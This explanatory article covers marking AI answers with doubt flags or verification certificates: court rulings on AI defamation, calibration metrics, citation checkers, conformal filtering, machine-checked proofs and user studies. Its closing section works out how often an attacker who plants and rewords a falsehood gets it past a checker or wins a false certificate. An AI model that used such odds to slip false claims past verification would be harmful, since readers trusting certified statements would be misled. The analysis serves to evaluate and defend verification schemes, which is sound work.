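The case was also unusually weak. Riehl discovered the error within 90 minutes, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. The court held that Walters had not shown negligence or "actual malice", which would have required showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers alone could defeat liability, there would be no point in bringing such cases.

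A Delaware court has since declined to treat disclaimers as an automatic defence. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false reports that he had been accused of sexual assault and had a criminal record. Google argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would rely on the output. In July, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The judge had no evidence of what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were, or whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them.

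Starbuck also alleges that he warned Google's legal department before the statements appeared, whereas Walters had no evidence that OpenAI knew its output would probably be false. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, while reader belief was a central point in *Walters*. The court has not decided whether Google is liable, so the disclaimer may still help Google after both sides have gathered evidence.

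German law gave Google less protection. In May 2026, the Munich regional court LG München I (2026) granted a temporary injunction to two publishing companies that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked to scams. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The judges responded that a false statement is not normally excused because readers can check it. They added that the summary itself did not warn that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

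The first linked source did not mention the publishers, so the citation made an invented claim look certified. Google challenged the ruling in June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about AI Overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that these summaries stayed close to the ordinary search results and linked every statement to a result. The Berlin judges saw them as a presentation of search results rather than as Google's own advertising. The two rulings can both stand because trademark and defamation law apply different tests. Together they give developers a legal reason to check that each sentence matches its source, even if they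 never display a certificate.

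## How a statement in an AI answer is judged doubtful or verified

Automatic checkers usually score each statement in an AI answer by how likely it is to be true. A developer then sets cut-offs to flag statements that score low and certify those that score high, so the same checker can support both flags and certificates.

### One score, two cut-offs

Suppose a checker scores ten statements from 0 to 1. Seven are true and three are false.

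| Statement | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| In fact | true | true | true | false | true | true | true | false | true | false |

The next table counts the checker's mistakes at four possible cut-offs.

| Cut-off | False statements above it | True statements below it |
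|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 |
| 0.90 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 7 |

The middle column counts misses and the last column counts false alarms, whether the developer flags everything below the cut-off or certifies everything above it.

A cut-off of 0.50 is reasonable for flags, because it catches two of the three false statements and puts a needless warning on only one true statement. It is too low for certificates, since one of the seven would go to a false statement. At 0.90, all three certificates would be correct, but seven of the ten statements would be flagged, four of them true. A developer who uses both marks might therefore flag statements below 0.50 and certify those above 0.90. Statements D to G would get neither mark. Labelling them "not checked" would be wrong, because they were checked but the result was unclear.

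D is false but has a high score, so any cut-off that flags it also flags four true statements. Only a better scoring method would fix this.

Designers can also display the same score in other ways. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared highlighting only text that scored below 0.5 with colouring every phrase from red to green. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tried highlighting doubtful text in orange and sound text in blue. It also tried deleting the doubtful text or making it vaguer, which led users to trust the assistant more.

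### Signs of doubt

The easiest source of a score is the model's own *token probabilities*, the likelihoods it assigns to possible next tokens. If the model gave "1,200" a likelihood of only 40% when stating the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen in milligrams, a checker could flag the number. But a low likelihood may only mean that the model had several good wordings available. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) add that many companies do not give outsiders these probabilities, and that training a model on human feedback can distort them.

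A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and needs only one answer. However, earlier research reviewed by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models often overstate their confidence and that the wording of the request affects the result.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures the disagreement after grouping answers by meaning, so that "1,200 mg" and "1.2 grams" count as the same answer. The entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers give the maximum dose as 1,200 mg, two give 2,400 mg and one gives 3,200 mg, the entropy is 1.16 bits. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 3.32 bits if all ten differed.

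Generating several answers takes more computation than generating one, and comparing them misses any error that the model makes every time. Answers can also disagree because the question is vague. The usual limit for ibuprofen without a prescription is 1,200 mg a day, but doctors can prescribe more, so each of the three answers could be right for some people.

Finally, a model may express doubt unprompted, either by stating in its answer that it found no source or by declining to answer. This can be the most useful flag because it can include a reason, but it is unreliable. Research cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that training models to reason at length can make them less likely to acknowledge that a question has no answer. A model may also express doubt only because the user does. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested how models respond to challenges and found that Claude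 Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to being told it was wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro was much more stable.

### How well calibrated are current models?

A stated confidence of 95% is a good basis for a certificate only if about 95% of such statements are true. Here is a model that falls short of this on 100 statements:

| Stated confidence | Statements | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
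| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of statements in each row. Here it is 11.5 points, or 0.115. That is close to the best results in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which asked models to fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had errors of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13.

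For certificates, the error at the highest confidence level matters most. In the proof test, that error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. The three models would therefore produce certificates of quite different quality, even though their average errors were nearly the same.

Good calibration is not enough to separate true statements from false ones. The model in the table would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 72% confidence in every statement, since 72 of the 100 are true, but no confidence cut-off could then tell the true from the false. The *Brier score* penalises both this failure and poor calibration. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

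ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to compare 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

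How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy also depends heavily on the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models on reading charts and on answering questions from a folder of invented financial documents. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence of 97.9% was close to its accuracy of 97.1%. On the document questions, it was still about 98% confident but was right only 79–83% of the time. The size of that gap is uncertain, because Sánchez found that several of the study's results depended on which program graded the answers. But a developer who used the charts to set a confidence cut-off for certificates would have certified many wrong answers about the documents.

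### What each certificate covers

Confidence scores come from the same model that wrote the answer, so they are better suited to flagging doubtful statements than to certifying verified ones. A certificate needs a check that the reader can identify, and each of the main checks covers less than the word "verified" suggests.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
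| Comparison with a source | The cited passage supports the claim | The source |
| Conformal filtering | A stated share of filtered answers, such as 90%, contain no false claim | Any particular answer |
| Expert review | A qualified person examined the statement and accepted it | The expert's judgement |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement says what the user meant |

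### Comparing claims with sources

Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the sore knee, "Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, so stop taking lisinopril until your knee is better." The drug leaflets support the first half, but the second half is dangerous advice. A checker that compared the whole sentence with the leaflets might pass it because they support the first half. Careful checkers therefore split an answer into separate claims, find a relevant passage for each and judge whether the passage supports it. A sentence should get a certificate only if all its claims pass.

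Sánchez describes a real case in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of figures alongside invented explanations. A certificate for the figures would have been correct, but readers could easily have assumed it also covered the explanations.

Deciding whether a passage supports a claim can be difficult. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five automatic checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already judged. The table shows the results, converted into false-alarm and miss rates.

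| Checker | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 3% |

AttrScore-3B, DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o differ mainly in where their cut-offs are normally set, which is largely why DeBERTa-NLI looks far stricter than AttrScore-3B. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs so that all three caught the same share of unsupported claims, they performed about equally well.

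A strict checker's certificates are reliable, but its flags are nearly useless. If 900 of 1,000 citations support their claims, then at the rates in the table DeBERTa-NLI would certify 228 citations, three of them wrongly, and flag 675 sound ones. AttrScore-3B would certify 856, 46 of them wrongly, and flag 90 sound ones.

Goo and colleagues then ran all five checkers on the same citations from AI research assistants. The share judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending only on the checker. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but their agreement on which to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 would be complete agreement. Certificates therefore depend less than flags on the choice of checker, although agreement on sound citations is also easier to reach because most citations are sound.

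### How often AI citations support the claim

Audits of AI citations are hard to compare because their results depend heavily on the choice of checker. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with web search.

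*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found worse results with harder questions about law, medicine, research and coding, asked in multi-turn conversations. Its checker read the full text of cited sources, including PDFs, where it could. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Small models do even worse. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), about 42% of an assistant's cited claims lacked support even in the best setting. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the best assistants today may do better.

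Besides supporting the claim, a cited source has to exist and be a good one for the question. In one setting, the small assistant's citations supported 58% of its claims, but it had cited only 40% of the papers it should have. Even a good source can be wrong. If a leaflet gives an incorrect dose and an assistant repeats it, the answer will still get a valid "Checked against leaflet" mark.

### Dropping claims until the error rate is low enough

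So far, the developer has had to choose the cut-offs by judgement. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a way to calculate one that meets a stated error rate. To make at least 90% of answers free of false claims, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Have people label every claim in 99 sample answers as true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims. For the ten statements above, this is just over 0.88, which leaves only A, B and C.
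3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and choose the 90th.
4. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below the chosen cut-off.

The guarantee holds because a new answer's lowest safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 sample answers' cut-offs. In at least 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the chosen cut-off, so the filter removes every false claim. In general, for n sample answers and a permitted error rate α, the developer picks the cut-off at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

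The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the filter delete more true claims. Of the ten statements, it would delete four true ones to remove three false ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which extends the method to chains of reasoning, explains that a claim counts as true only in the sense that it follows from claims the developer has accepted as ground truth.

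The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that new answers and the sample answers must behave as if they came from the same shuffled pile. If users start asking about different subjects, the guarantee may fail. Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across questions. If three-quarters of questions are easy and the filter succeeds on 98% of them, it can fail on a third of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall. A certificate on an answer to a hard question would then be much less reliable than the overall rate suggests.

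Goo and colleagues adapted the method to citations, choosing the cut-off to catch a stated share of the unsupported ones. When the assumption did not hold, because the unsupported citations were harder to spot than those in the sample, a cut-off meant to catch 90% of them caught only 37%. They advise recalibrating with examples from the field where the assistant will work.

### Machine-checked proof

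Mathematics and software allow a much stronger certificate. Proof-checking programs such as Lean and Rocq each have their own formal language and a small core, the *kernel*, that checks proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. A proof can cover every possible input, including those a fuzz test never tries. Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed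 for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that no input under 64 megabytes will cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in 239 test programs that use the libraries. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

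The proofs do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, or versions compiled for other processors. They also do not show that a library works correctly. A calendar library could pass while getting every date wrong, if it never crashed. "No crashes in these tests on any input under 64 MB" would be an accurate certificate, but "verified library" would imply far more than Claude proved. Anthropic is also publishing the formal statements that Claude could not prove, so readers can distinguish failed proofs from those never attempted.

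A proof can also be valid while its formal statement is wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports that a cryptographic library's formal description of ML-KEM, an encryption method, had differed from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. A complete proof would have shown only that the code matched the wrong description. The developers had told the proof tool to accept that part without a proof, but the project's status page still marked it "yes" on all three counts.

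Models make this kind of mistake when they write the formal statements themselves. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that Claude sometimes swapped "for every" and "there exists", which is like confusing "every lock has a key" with "one key opens every lock". The company recommends that people write the statements and leave only the proofs to the model.

Reading the statements is much less work than reading the proofs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the security properties and the processor's behaviour. People also have to trust some other software. The blogger kirancodes, in *who watches the watchers*, ran a verified compression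 program on many test inputs and found a memory bug in the Lean software it ran on.

### When the checker is weaker than the model

Most statements can't be written in a form that a proof assistant's kernel can check, so the strictest available certificate is often an expert's approval. But the best models now outperform experts at some tasks, so an expert who disagrees with a model may be wrong.

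*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that specialists supplied with answers. A leading expert without AI would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem. GPT-6 Astra, using web search, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

Chandra and colleagues first gave the model a lower score because they thought it had made errors in several more problems. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions, and in each case the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution. They also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the grading key had to allow for the different choices. If they had trusted the original solutions, they would have flagged several correct answers as false.

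Suppose a model gets 2% of such problems wrong, an expert gets 5% wrong, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 problems, they would disagree on 68 or 69, and only the expert would be wrong in 49 of those, so about 70% of the expert's flags would be mistakes. Agreement is much more informative, because the answers are hard-to-guess numbers, and two solvers with unrelated errors will rarely arrive at the same wrong one. An expert weaker than the model can still issue good certificates, but the expert's flags should only prompt a second look, as they did in the physics study.

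This argument holds only if the expert and the model work independently. Some of the specialists used AI tools to solve their own problems, and if those tools have the same weakness as the tested model, both could give the same wrong answer. The model's own doubts cannot safely replace the expert's, because GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible to solve when it had no web search.

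A proof kernel can check the work of a far more capable model because checking a formal step is mechanical. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, about 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. The kernel can check every line of that proof, though it could never have found the proof itself. Human experts needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof.

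## What users do with flags and certificates in AI answers

Flags and certificates on AI answers are useful only if people respond to them sensibly. Some researchers have asked users how much they trust a marked answer, and others have recorded whether users make the right decision or check the sources. The results often differ because a mark can change users' trust without improving their decisions, or vice versa.

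### Trust in marked answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested both kinds of mark. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The wording was the same for everyone, but the additions differed between groups. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale and reported how willing they were to share it with a friend.

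One group saw links to sources, another saw coloured highlighting, and a third first read an explanation of how AI search works. Green highlighting meant that Google Search had found content similar to the statement, so it was a modest certificate with a stated check. Orange meant that the search had found different content or nothing relevant, so it flagged both contradicted and unsupported statements. Some highlighted answers had both colours and others had only orange. The table compares each group with people who saw the plain AI answer.

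| Addition | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These changes are small on a seven-point scale, and the change for links is the less certain of the two that matter. When Li and Aral randomly reassigned people to groups 500 times, 3% of the trials produced a difference in trust as large as the one for links.

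In the highlighting group, people trusted answers with only orange marks 0.34 points less than answers with both orange and green marks, and were 0.49 points less willing to share them. Li and Aral report that both versions lowered trust, but their figures suggest that the green marks offset most of the effect of the orange ones. If between a third and a half of this group's answers had only orange marks, trust in the two-colour answers was within 0.05 points of trust in plain text.

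Lower trust may have been warranted, because the researchers used orange to highlight claims for which they had found conflicting evidence. The experiment measured trust rather than correct judgement, but the results for one of the nine answers may indicate how links and highlighting affected judgement. When asked how governments fight inflation, AI Overviews had included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and had cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, and highlighting significantly lowered it.

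### Citations that support nothing

Li and Aral also tested whether the links had to work. In seven of the nine answers, they sometimes swapped one link for a bad one. The bad link was broken in five of those answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. However, the other links in those answers were still good, so the result does not show that people would accept an entirely invented list of sources.

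Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In their study, 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given unrelated links, taken from other participants' questions.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, probably because every random link was wrong and readers could see a citation's address by hovering over it. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Even the relevant citations were search results that the researchers' program found after ChatGPT had written the answer, and nobody had confirmed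 that they supported it. A citation can therefore affect readers like a certificate even when nobody has checked the answer.

### What "high confidence" means to people

To study confidence labels, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer in June 2025. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high. Most groups also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a text label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

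On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The averages for correct and wrong answers happened to be the same two numbers. The marks therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between correct and wrong answers. Marking a wrong answer "high confidence" would roughly cancel what little ability readers had to see that it was wrong.

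The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most when a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence, though part of this larger fall probably removed the extra trust that the mark had created. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should err towards stating too little confidence. This makes sense for users who discover the error, but many users will never discover an error in medical advice.

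Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had "double-checked". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

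If "85% confident" is read as a probability, users should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. A user who takes it to mean "already checked" will expect almost no errors, treating the model's estimate of its own reliability as a certificate. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this mistake is, but a label such as "AI's own estimate, not checked" would at least make it harder to make.

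### Do flags lead to better decisions?

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured choices as well as opinions in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 120 people to compare pairs of SUVs and pick the one with more cargo space for its length, using a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. One group saw plain text. Another saw red highlighting on any measurement the model had given a likelihood of 50% or less. A third saw the same red highlighting, plus green on all the other measurements.

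For the last pair, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement marked in red. Only 26% of the plain-text group chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red alone and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The two coloured displays contained the same information because the program scored every measurement, so a number without red in one display would have been green in the other. Coverage was complete, as with Chilean food packets, so the two displays should work about equally well. With about 40 people in each group, a gap of five points could easily be chance.

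Trust hardly differed between the three groups in this experiment. They rated the tool's reliability at 4.1, 3.8 and 4.0 on a five-point scale, and neither coloured display differed significantly from plain text. The main benefit of the flags was that people could see when to look again, which would have been missed if only trust had been measured.

The conditions were unusually favourable. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so the red marks were mostly in the right place. Anyone who asked again could get the right numbers, whereas a real assistant may repeat its mistake. Even with this help, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong vehicle.

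### "I'm not sure, but"

An assistant can also express doubt in the wording of its answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some of them, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

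People answered an estimated 63.9% of the questions correctly when the AI's answers had no hedges, 72.8% with "I'm not sure", and 67.9% with the impersonal wording. The increase with the impersonal wording was not statistically significant. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. The next table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

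| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group: answer without hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group: answer with hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" group: answer without hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group: answer with hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

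Hedges helped people reject wrong answers, but they also led some people to reject right ones. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Bo, Wan and Anderson found the same trade-off when an interface highlighted uncertain parts of an answer.

The table allows a rough estimate of how accurate a flag has to be. "I'm not sure" raised the share of correct responses by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. The phrase therefore increases correct responses overall if more than 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%, of the answers it is attached to are wrong. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is about 43%.

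In the earlier worked example, 64% of the flagged statements were false, so flags would easily pass this test. For the improved assistant, only 14% were false. If readers reacted as Kim's participants did, hedges on those statements would cause more mistakes than they prevented.

These thresholds are uncertain because Kim and colleagues' breakdown was exploratory. The thresholds also hold only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a harmful dose is much worse than a needless call to a pharmacist, a developer should be willing to flag statements that are less likely to be wrong than the thresholds require.

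People who saw the wording that helped most, "I'm not sure," were the least willing to use the system. They averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw the impersonal version. A company that chose its wording to keep users would probably pick the impersonal version, even though it helped less.

### Answers without a hedge

Kim and colleagues' data show no clear sign that hedging some AI answers makes people trust the others more, as would happen if the implied truth effect carried over from headlines. People who never saw a hedge rated their confidence in the AI's answers at 3.95 out of 5. In the groups that saw hedges, confidence in the unhedged answers was 3.88 when the hedges said "I'm not sure" and 3.95 when they used the impersonal wording.

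When an unhedged answer was wrong, the "I'm not sure" group also did better than the group that saw no hedges (43.6% against 33.0%), perhaps because seeing doubt expressed on one question reminded people that the assistant could be wrong on the next. But the impersonal wording had no such benefit, and the estimates come from separate statistical models, so the difference may not be real.

This is weak evidence against an implied truth effect. Untagged headlines gained only about one point out of 100 in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, and Kim's groups of about 100 people were too small to detect a change of that size. Because the hedges were random, a missing hedge gave readers no information about the answer. If a competent checker placed the hedges, a missing one would be informative, and readers might respond to it more strongly.

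### How often people check

In a survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, 94.7% said they verify its answers some of the time. Records of what people do are less encouraging. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (about 10%). Kim and colleagues' participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, depending on the group, but they had clicked a link for only 31–35%. Some apparently counted reading the titles in the list of links as reading the sources.

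Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so this finding doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Answers with random citations that people had checked had no detectable trust advantage over answers with no citations, averaging 7.55 out of 10 compared with 7.73.

Interest in links also fades quickly. Li and Aral found that people spent about six seconds longer per page when an answer had links, but they spent most of that extra time on the first three of the nine answers. Even when a bad link appeared in the first answer, while people were paying the most attention, they showed no clear loss of trust.

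Flags had opposite effects on checking in different experiments. Highlighting made Li and Aral's participants spend about five seconds less on each page, and even less when all the marks were orange. They seem to have dismissed the flagged answers rather than investigated them. Kim's participants did their own web search after an estimated 34% of answers that began with "I'm not sure", compared with 23% of the unhedged answers the same group saw.

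Spatharioti and colleagues found an even clearer increase in useful follow-up questions. Among people who began by asking the tool to compare both vehicles, two of the 19 in the plain-text group asked one in either of the last two tasks. In the groups with colours, five of 24 did so on the second task, where the first answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 on the last task, where it was often wrong. The flags therefore prompted extra questions mainly on the task where people had more errors to catch.

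The most likely reason for the difference is that Kim's and Spatharioti's participants had to answer a question and could look further, while Li and Aral's only had to give a rating, and the highlighted answers had no links. The woman with the sore knee has a real decision to make, so a flag on the advice about three days of ibuprofen may well prompt her to check it if checking is easy. The flag could open the relevant part of the leaflet or suggest a question for her pharmacist.

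Certificates would also benefit from showing the evidence behind a claim. Warren's interviewees wanted to see the exact supporting passage, though one said she would skip the sources when in a hurry. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people engaged more with evidence that opened within the page than with links to other sites. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which people who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on an answer, although they still accepted some wrong ones.

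### Standing disclaimers

None of these studies tested a chatbot's standing disclaimer. In the closest test, Li and Aral showed 812 people an explanation before they read any answers. It warned that AI search can misrepresent facts and be biased, but also described how high-quality web results reduce its errors. On average, the explanation changed neither trust nor willingness to share, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it.

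A short disclaimer without the reassurance might work differently. For example, Clayton and colleagues' general warning lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

The medical answers in Warren and colleagues' study all ended with advice to consult a health professional, another kind of standing disclaimer. It appeared below both the correct and the dangerous dose of labetalol. People rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others, at 3.6 against about 3.7, but this may be because they are more careful about medicine, rather than because of the disclaimer.

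Repeated warnings may also change what people think a warning is for. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI expressed uncertainty. Most (102) said it couldn't answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding blame or following a rule about medical advice. More people would probably think so if every medical answer carried the same hedge.

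### Certificates on their own

Li and Aral compared flags alone with flags and certificates together, as did Spatharioti's team, and Pennycook and colleagues did the same with headlines. None of the experiments on AI answers described here compared the decisions of users who saw only certificates with those of users who saw only flags. Some groups saw only citations, but a citation does not state that anyone has checked the claim. It is therefore unclear whether users would treat a sentence without a certificate as unchecked, as probably wrong, or as no different from the rest.

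A direct test would use the same answers and the same checker for everyone and vary only the display: no marks, flags, certificates, or a three-state scheme. The checker would have to leave many statements unexamined, because if it examined them all, flags and certificates would be equivalent. Participants would make decisions that depended on both marked and unmarked sentences, because ratings of a whole answer cannot show how people treat each kind.

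The test would also need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points between two displays, the gap between Spatharioti's coloured groups. It would have to use a current assistant, because these experiments used AI answers and tools from 2023 to mid-2025, and people who seldom catch today's assistants in an error may pay less attention to the marks.

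## How each scheme fares when someone tries to beat it

Most of the false statements in the worked examples so far have been honest mistakes. But outsiders may plant falsehoods on purpose, providers may lose users because of their own marks, and training may teach a model not to reveal its uncertainty.

### The odds for a planted falsehood

The checker from the worked example examines half of all statements and passes 20% of the false ones it examines. If someone plants a false claim, such as that a herbal capsule is safe to take with lisinopril, it has a 60% chance of escaping a flag, because the checker may never examine it (50%) or may examine it and miss the error (10%). The claim has only a 10% chance of receiving a certificate, because the checker would have to examine it and miss the error.

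An attacker can try again by rewording the claim or posting it somewhere else. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.4ⁿ under flags and 1 − 0.9ⁿ under certificates.

| Tries | Escapes a flag at least once | Wins a certificate at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% |

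Getting a false statement certified is harder than keeping it unflagged, but it helps the attacker more. A reader who infers correctly gives a certified statement a 97.7% chance of being true and an unflagged one 93.6%, so the reader doubts a falsely certified statement about a third as much as one that wrongly escaped a flag.

A planted falsehood that fails to get a certificate is simply left unmarked, and the same reader still gives it an 84% chance of being true, whereas a flag would cut that to 36%. After a single attempt, the reader's average belief in the falsehood is 71% under flags and 85% under certificates. Certificates therefore mainly protect people who refuse to act without one.

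Attacks also make a certificate, or the absence of a flag, a less reliable sign that a statement is true. Suppose attackers add 100 falsehoods to the 2,000 statements, try each one ten times and keep the best result. About 65 get certificates, which raises the share of certified statements that are false from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the flagging scheme, nearly all 100 avoid a flag, and the share of unflagged statements that are false rises from 6.4% to 11.1%.

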